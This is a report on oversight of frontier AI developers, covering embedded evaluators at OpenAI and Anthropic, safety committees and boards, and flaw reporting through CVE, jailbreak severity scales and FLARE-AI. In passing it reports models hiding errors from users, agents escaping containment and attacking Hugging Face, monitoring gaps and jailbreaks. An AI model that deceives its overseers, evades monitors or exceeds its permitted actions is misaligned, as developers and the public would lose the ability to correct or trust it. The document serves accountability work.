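OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. If the summary omits a subject, readers therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers found no problem or OpenAI removed their description of one. METR had better terms for its Hugging Face report and could mark important redactions in it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

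OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They would have needed to repeat their attacks on the patched system and try variations, since a patch can stop one attack but not a similar one. The reviewers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during their visit, so the findings are a poor guide to OpenAI's monitoring by October.

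In both trials, one or two outsiders found new weaknesses within three weeks. This is good evidence that such visits help the companies, although the public has little basis for judging how serious the weaknesses were.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

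Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic worries that its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work with other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic still tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The six also work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the group's work.

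Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

Even narrow categories can cover a lot of important evidence. In METR's autumn assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was able to tell readers so. The promise also doesn't seem to apply to everything METR does with Anthropic, because the company could have vetoed METR's review of the misalignment section in its August risk report, which came out on 20 October.

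Anthropic is building a three-tier system for evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. After that review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

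Anthropic wants assessors to have enough expertise to recognise when a test has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned. It also wants them to be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is an awkward choice given the independence requirement. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

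Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but still has a commercial reason to keep its partner happy. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add embedded reviewers as its models become more capable.

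METR's experience at OpenAI supports Krell's point about volume. Three investigators there could not read all the material on a single week's events, even with an AI model doing much of the reading. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR and takes part voluntarily.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments on 16 November. Its partners are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible for the work.

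| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI detect it? | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | How can a view of models' internal workings help OpenAI monitor and correct training? |
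| Length | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Models and records | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Samples of checkpoints, training and test runs, and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models with their chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
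| Contact with staff | Employees chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Depends on "agreed access", which OpenAI has not defined | Researchers approved by OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings |
| Payment | – | None | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
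| Publication | Two reports | After redaction | One report, on released models only | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo will send a team of six to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If OpenAI could not detect such reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts would be weak evidence that none occurred.

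According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This finding makes the claim about training worth checking. Apollo will be able to question checkpoints from partway through training and read the models' recorded reasoning alongside the rewards they received. OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property.

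METR's main assessment concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. OpenAI has chosen the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and change its experiments as it learns more. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two also have a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again. METR could use that test to check the repairs OpenAI reported after the summer trial, if the terms allow it.

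Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests, and can ask for more access during the pilot. It will publish its requests, whether OpenAI approved or declined them, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers could then see, for example, if OpenAI had refused to provide transcripts from the month when a problem began. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

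Goodfire is the least like an independent assessor. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He points to a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker basis for public trust because the company will mainly be helping OpenAI's researchers.

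### From an employee's remark to a published finding

Assessors who spend months in an office will learn things from conversation that they could not easily learn from documents. Apollo cannot publish information from such conversations unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. METR used attestations differently, to learn facts about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it could not check.

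This rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story. A formal statement is also more useful to readers than an anonymous remark, and harder for the company to deny later. But the rule gives OpenAI a say in which of its employees' observations the public hears about.

Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a faulty scoring program spent two weeks rewarding a model for hiding its mistakes. If the engineer is not on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who is afraid of managers might then say nothing. The list does help the people on it by giving them clear permission to talk, whereas OpenAI was still writing its policies when Korbak worked with METR.

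After talking to the engineer, Apollo would look for evidence of its own. If its agreement covers the model and period of the training run, Apollo could read the recorded rewards and compare checkpoints from before and after the fault. If these confirmed the engineer's account, Apollo could publish the finding in its report on training incentives. OpenAI might ask it to remove details of how the scoring program works, and Apollo could explain how the redaction affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

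If the run is outside the agreement, or OpenAI withholds the records, Apollo would have to ask for an attestation. If OpenAI provided one, Apollo could report the fault on OpenAI's word. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would learn that OpenAI would not confirm something about training, but they would not learn about the fault.

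What Transluce could publish would depend on whether OpenAI had released the model. At least one of the models Transluce will study is available only inside OpenAI, and Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. If the fault had made only that model deceptive, and OpenAI's tests had missed the deception, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The public report would cover only released models. The same tests might have worked well on those, so the public could think better of OpenAI's testing than the committee does.

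This is a serious limitation, because the risks of internal models are a major reason for placing assessors inside companies. OpenAI may reasonably want to keep competitors from learning what an unreleased model can do, but Transluce could report that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in the model without naming it or describing its abilities. Transluce does not say whether it could publish such a result after OpenAI released the model.

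At Anthropic, an engineer could tell METR's team about the same fault as if talking to a colleague. METR could publish its findings without the company's approval, though Anthropic could still remove details in the categories fixed in advance. If the explanation depended on the model's architecture, the engineer would need internal approval to give it to METR.

### Whether this is employee-like access

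Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's four agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said the assessors' access was very narrow and only two of the four seemed really allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff talk to each other. She argued that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

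Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He thinks embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than being hired for a specific job. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his description. Apollo's access, for example, covers agreed claims about particular models over particular periods.

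Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and with credible partners. He notes that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September, but did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. This looks like a retreat to him, though he hopes the pilots will lead to something better. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that a truly independent investigation would not let the company dictate different terms to each assessor.

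OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also says that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Ahmad defended the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

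Ahmad has a point about the depth of access. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer, whereas Apollo will be able to study rewards and checkpoints from inside a training run. OpenAI also has security reasons to give each organisation only the access it needs, since it is admitting four, while Anthropic has given its broadest access to only one.

The lack of standards is a weaker defence, because OpenAI did not need an industry standard to let assessors read Slack or speak freely with more of its staff. AEF-1 already sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. METR had published its proposal a month before OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic had shown that a company could give assessors the tools its own risk teams use.

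Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what both chief executives promised, mainly because METR's team can follow up on something unexpected without first negotiating a new scope. OpenAI's assessors also have some room to do this. At OpenAI, METR can choose what to investigate within its training run, and Transluce can request more access, although OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

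## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other oversight boards

Outside assessors who find a serious problem at an AI company can report it, and sometimes publish it, but they cannot make the company act on it. An oversight board can have that power. Suppose an assessor finds that a model due for release next month lies about its work, but the managers responsible for the release think the problem is minor. Without a board, the assessor has to persuade those managers. A board with authority over releases can read the whole finding, including parts too sensitive to publish, and order a delay.

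At OpenAI, this is the job of the Safety and Security Committee. Its members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

### From advice to an approval right

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024). The company was starting to train a new frontier model and had just disbanded its superalignment team. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named Sam Altman as one of the four directors on it, so he was helping to advise the board on the safety of a company he ran. Five senior employees also sat on the committee, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

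The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices, and the company adopted the committee's recommendations in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes a new, independent committee without Altman. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who led the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI declined to tell Obsolete why Altman had left the committee.

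The committee's powers grew again, at least on paper, in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained commitments before allowing it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee under the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

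| Date | Members named | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, with five employees; Paul Nakasone joined in June | Make recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | With the full board, delay a release until OpenAI addresses safety concerns |
| October 2025 | Kolter continues as chair | Approve company actions on safety and security, and require safety measures up to halting a release |
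| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | – |

The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety or security. In principle, Kolter and his colleagues could block the release of a profitable model because they distrusted the tests, without showing that it had crossed a threshold.

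It is less clear whether they can stop a company from training a model or using it internally. The agreement with California gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure the agreement mentions is halting a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so the power to halt releases would not have stopped them. The contract between the nonprofit and the company might settle the question. OpenAI has to give California a copy but has not published it.

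### What the committee hears

The company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Under the 2024 arrangements, the committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, and meets people from the safety and security teams. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he has "full observation rights" at meetings of the company's board (Fortune, 2025). He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, plus any other information they get about AI safety.

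These rights are broad, but they mostly entitle Kolter to information that someone at the company has already decided to share. If engineers do not recognise a problem, or their managers do not report it, it will not appear in the directors' papers.

In the Hugging Face attack, for example, even an honest briefing at the end of June could have given the committee little reason to worry. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers who had criticised the restructuring, notes that OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity with the cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". OpenAI has also acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations involved.

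### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI also has a similarly named safety body, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group decides which dangers to test for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. In April 2025 its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. The position rotates every year. OpenAI had not named the other members when Obsolete reported on the group.

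The advisory group has the technical knowledge, while the committee has formal authority and sits outside management. Suppose the group concludes that a model is skilled at hacking but that its filters are good enough for release. The committee can accept that judgement, ask for more evidence, or halt the release. To disagree on technical grounds, however, it needs people who can find any flaws in the group's reasoning, and the group's members work for the company whose model is under review.

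The group's rules are also out of date. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework did not reflect the powers confirmed in the committee's agreement with California. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. The new framework is the one whose breach can bring penalties in California, but it does not assign these decisions to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI might therefore face no legal penalty for bypassing the group, though doing so would break the older framework.

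### Appeals from outside assessors

The embedded assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026 could give the committee a source of information other than management. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists oversight and dispute resolution among the programme's protocols.

Transluce says that, under its agreement, disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to its contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to the company's executives and the committee. If that fails, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly, so a manager cannot block a complaint just by not forwarding it.

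Suppose Transluce asks for transcripts from a month in which it suspects that OpenAI's tests missed deception, and OpenAI refuses. Transluce could explain to the committee why that month matters, and the committee could ask the company for the transcripts. But the published terms do not explicitly make the committee's view binding on OpenAI. The committee's approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", and the company might argue that a dispute over an assessor's access, or over a redaction to protect a trade secret, falls outside that right. The terms also set no deadline for a decision, and an appeal that took a month would be nearly useless in a six-week pilot.

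The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, including those on internal models that Transluce cannot publish. The committee could then require better tests before OpenAI released such a model, but the public would not learn whether it had.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises a different protection, an assessor's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. An assessor also needs a way to appeal for missing evidence, because a public complaint might not persuade the company to hand it over. If a committee rejects a reasonable appeal, the assessor can still tell readers that evidence is missing.

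### What the committee has decided

Most of what the public knows about the committee's decisions comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

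This is good evidence that the committee is more than a formality. But in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter does not name the models, describe the concerns or say how long the delays lasted. Two delays of a week over missing paperwork would be very different from two delays of three months over evidence of deception. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

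The committee's role before the Hugging Face attack is unknown. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain agents. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the attack. This is a suitable job for the committee, though it may have to judge an investigation into failures of its own oversight.

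GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated as having critical hacking ability, tested the committee's role more directly. The Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for such a model before one existed. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and evaluation in August and promised to revise the framework, but had not revised it when it gave Astra the designation. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards it should already have written down. Its review attributes these decisions to OpenAI and none of them to the committee.

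The committee is also partly responsible for the rules. In 2024 OpenAI said that an integrated framework for launching models would need the committee's approval. If the framework had no safeguards ready for a model as capable as Astra, the committee could have asked for them well before August 2026, and it may have done so in private.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, Reuters reported. There appears to be no public account of whether the committee demanded this, approved it or learned of it afterwards. A safety process should stop a release when test results are bad, but this case can't count as evidence that the committee is effective unless somebody discloses its role.

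On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its embedded assessments, California sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that the company recently admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If the figure is right, the court might usefully ask how many of these cases reached the committee, and how soon.

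### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company by choosing directors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trust's special class of shares lets it elect and remove some board members, with the number rising over time to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 for a government job.

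The trust does not approve individual models. A trustee who believed an imminent release was dangerous could warn the directors, but could not stop the release alone. Replacing directors takes longer than most release decisions. Over several years, however, the power to replace them could have wider effects than a right to block releases, because a board can change a company's budget, training plans and chief executive.

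Anthropic also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a precaution in case an experimental arrangement failed, but it also means that investors could weaken the trust in a serious dispute.

OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar power, since it alone appoints the company's directors. The nonprofit's board would find it difficult to use this power against them at present because most of the same people sit on both boards. They would have to conclude that they were failing as company directors and remove themselves.

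### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company deployed them widely. In June 2024, The New York Times reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

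Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. The meeting had lasted about six hours, and nobody had mentioned that the approval was missing.

A rule that requires a board's permission works only if the company asks for it, or if somebody tells the board when the company doesn't ask. In this case, OpenAI's directors had more authority than the joint safety board, but they learned about the test by chance.

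### Five tests of an oversight board

Members of an oversight board should be independent of the people whose decisions they review. OpenAI's committee is more independent than it was in 2024, when Altman and five of his employees were on it. But when Not For Private Gain wrote its review, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

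The attorneys general had asked for more separation. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano will attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to satisfy this requirement. California's slightly different version requires a "current" director of the nonprofit to serve only there, which might mean someone who, unlike Christiano, was already on its board in October 2025.

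Christiano brings technical knowledge and a willingness to criticise OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives subjective estimates of the risk of permanently losing control of AI: 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, which should help him understand its research but makes him less of an outsider.

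One expert cannot replace a technical staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anybody to help the committee, whose members all work part-time. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Yet the California Attorney General's agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. The board could therefore insist on a team of engineers, so any lack of staff is hard to blame on the company alone. Staff on loan from the company would still depend on it for their careers, so the nonprofit would do better to hire some of its own.

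The committee also needs a way to hear directly from reviewers. Transluce's agreement provides one for a short pilot, and the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed addressed their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. A better arrangement would let any assessor or employee write to the committee at any time and guarantee them an answer. The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI shows why this matters, since OpenAI's directors learned more from a remark in a hallway than from their formal meeting.

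Of the three boards, OpenAI's committee has the clearest authority to block a release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to act through directors, and Microsoft was able to start a test before the joint safety board had reviewed it. It is uncertain whether the OpenAI committee's authority extends to training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began.

The committee does worst on publication. The agreement with California does not require it to publish anything. The company must report every year on progress towards its mission, but the agreement does not require the report to cover the committee. The agreement entitles the attorney general to regular meetings with senior people from the company and with another of the nonprofit's committees, but not with the safety committee. The White House accord of September 2026 also promises board committees, so this gap could soon affect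 other companies.

### Secrecy and dependence on management

The best argument for such a board is that it can act on information the public should not have. An assessor might find that a model can break into a widely used type of server and that the company's filter fails to stop it. Publishing this before the filter is fixed would help attackers. If the assessor tells only the managers, they may decide to release the model on schedule and fix the filter afterwards. A board can hear the full account, question the assessor and the managers, and hold the model back until the fix works. It can do the same when the evidence depends on a trade secret that a public report could not disclose, such as a design that hides some of a model's reasoning.

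The argument against relying on boards is that they usually know only what management tells them. Part-time directors cannot read millions of transcripts or notice that a chart leaves out half the tests. A hopeful summary or a late report may mislead them even if no manager lies. Even METR's investigators, working on site at OpenAI, discovered that the first transcripts they received missed most of the Hugging Face attack only because they checked. A director reading a summary of those transcripts would have had little chance of noticing the gap.

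A board with its own staff and unredacted reports from assessors could solve much of this problem, but outsiders still couldn't tell a vigilant board from a passive one, because either might go a year without announcing an intervention. Christiano himself thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard to do when a committee publishes nothing about its decisions.

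The committee could disclose a good deal without endangering anyone. Each year it could publish how many releases it reviewed and delayed, how many appeals it received from assessors, how it ruled on them, and whether the company complied. Kolter told a court the number of formal delays, apparently without revealing any technical secret, but the public heard it only because Elon Musk had sued Sam Altman.

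## FLARE-AI and the reporting of flaws in AI systems

Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee because it has an agreement with the company, but most people who find a problem in an AI system have no such agreement with its developer. A security researcher who finds a flaw, or a doctor who notices a dangerous answer, needs to know where to report it, and the developer needs enough detail to reproduce it. The software industry has spent about three decades working out how to handle such reports, and most proposals for AI start from its methods.

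### Tracking flaws in software

Suppose a researcher discovers that strangers can read private messages on a chat program. She reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the program, and its engineers reproduce the problem and start work on a fix. The company or another authorised body gives the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, handles disputes over the numbers.

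The flaw also gets a severity score, usually from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score is higher if an attacker can work remotely, needs no password and does not have to trick a user into clicking anything. People who run the software use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first.

The researcher stays silent for an agreed period while the company prepares its fix, and then both publish. Without a deadline, the company could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely. Longpre and colleagues cite evidence that disclosure by outsiders makes companies release fixes much sooner.

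When several companies' products contain the same faulty code, a coordinator can warn them all at once. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It also helps the companies agree on a publication date, because a company that announced its fix early would alert attackers to the flaw in everyone else's products.

AI is now shortening these delays. Anthropic currently gives other organisations 90 days before it publishes the bugs it finds in their software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for the rest. If nobody answers a report, the company will aim to bring in a coordinator after 15 days. It reasons that if one model can find a bug, another probably can too, so secrecy protects users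 for less time than before. It will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

### Why AI flaws fit this system badly

Software companies confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it. An AI model may misbehave in only some attempts, so a developer who tries a few times may not see the flaw and may close the report.

A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions, but a person reporting a flaw in a commercial AI model may not know which version she tested. Most of these models run on the developer's servers, and the company can change the model or its filters without telling customers. If the flaw later disappears, the reporter cannot tell whether the company fixed it or an unrelated update hid it. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE entries related to machine learning, a figure that presumably leaves out ordinary bugs in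 the software used to build models.

Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that people who report an AI flaw often cannot know whether it came from the training data, human feedback or the product's built-in instructions. The developer may not know either. It can add a filter to block the bad answers, but if the flaw came from the training data, a later model trained on similar data may have the same flaw in a form the filter misses.

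Flaws can also spread between companies that share no code. Models often have the same weakness because their developers trained them on similar data or gave them similar designs. Engineers can search other products for a faulty software component, but they may have to test another model to find out whether it has the same weakness.

People can even disagree about whether a flaw exists. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The company showed the White House's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who says Anthropic does not pay her. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, she described the behaviour as "the model working as intended" for defensive security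 work.

Anthropic later restored access and published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic rates each jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The rating combines how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it.

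A rating on this scale can change even if the model does not. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if, as Anthropic assumes, no other tool could have found the flaw then. Today any scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

### The proposals of 2025

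In March 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the forerunner of FLARE-AI. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre described the situation at the time as "a little bit of the Wild West". Some people posted jailbreaks on social media, while others told only one company and left its competitors exposed.

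*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, which would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it breaks. The paper also recommends that reports on a model's answers state how often the bad answer appears. A developer can do much more with "14 failures in 200 attempts" than with a screenshot of one failure.

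It also proposes legal protection, known as safe harbor, for people who test in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which careful testing may require. A company would promise not to sue testers unless it had evidence that they had broken its rules for research. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the promise should cover account bans. In return, testers would have to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and responsibly report what they found.

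Companies have made such promises about software for years. Bugcrowd, which runs reporting programmes for companies and so has an interest in their growth, credits standard legal wording with making these promises normal. But each promise binds only the company that makes it. Someone checking whether a flaw affects five developers' models needs a promise from all five, and a single refusal may discourage the comparison.

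The remaining proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI much of what CERT/CC does for software. It would pass each report to the developers, the websites that host models, the makers of affected apps and, where appropriate, government agencies. For sensitive flaws it would set a date for publication and consider requests for more time. Longpre and Appel also want companies that pay bounties for reports of security bugs to pay them for reports of other flaws that make a system unsafe or untrustworthy.

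### What a FLARE-AI report contains and where it goes

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a website that implements part of this plan. Its developers released a public demo on 1 July 2026. Anyone can use it to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system.

A reporter starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site refuses the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. A complete report can include:

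| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Reporter | An identifier; contact details are optional |
| System | The model or product, and its version |
| Classification | Whether harm has occurred and whether an attacker could use the flaw |
| Description | What the system did, and when |
| Impact | The kind of harm and who suffers it, with separate ratings for individuals and for society |
| Evidence (optional) | Steps to reproduce the flaw, how often it appears, session identifiers and files |
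| Context (optional) | Location, the policy the flaw may break, and whether the reporter has published it or plans to |

Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The separate ratings for individuals and society came from researchers who noted that some flaws seem minor until many people encounter them. For example, a chatbot's flattery does little harm to one user but could matter a great deal across millions of conversations.

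The site produces a file that other organisations' software can read. It also suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers: the developers of the models she named, CERT/CC for a security weakness, or an incident database if someone has been harmed. The reporter decides who receives the file, and she can download it without sending it to anyone.

Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that her colleagues at CERT/CC review the reports they receive, check whether other companies' products share the weakness and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with everyone affected. They can also issue a CVE number and a public note.

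Much of this routing was still only planned at release. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Reporters had to send the file to any others themselves. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, which leaves less data to steal but means the recipients have to track each flaw until somebody fixes it.

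### How the authors built and tested it

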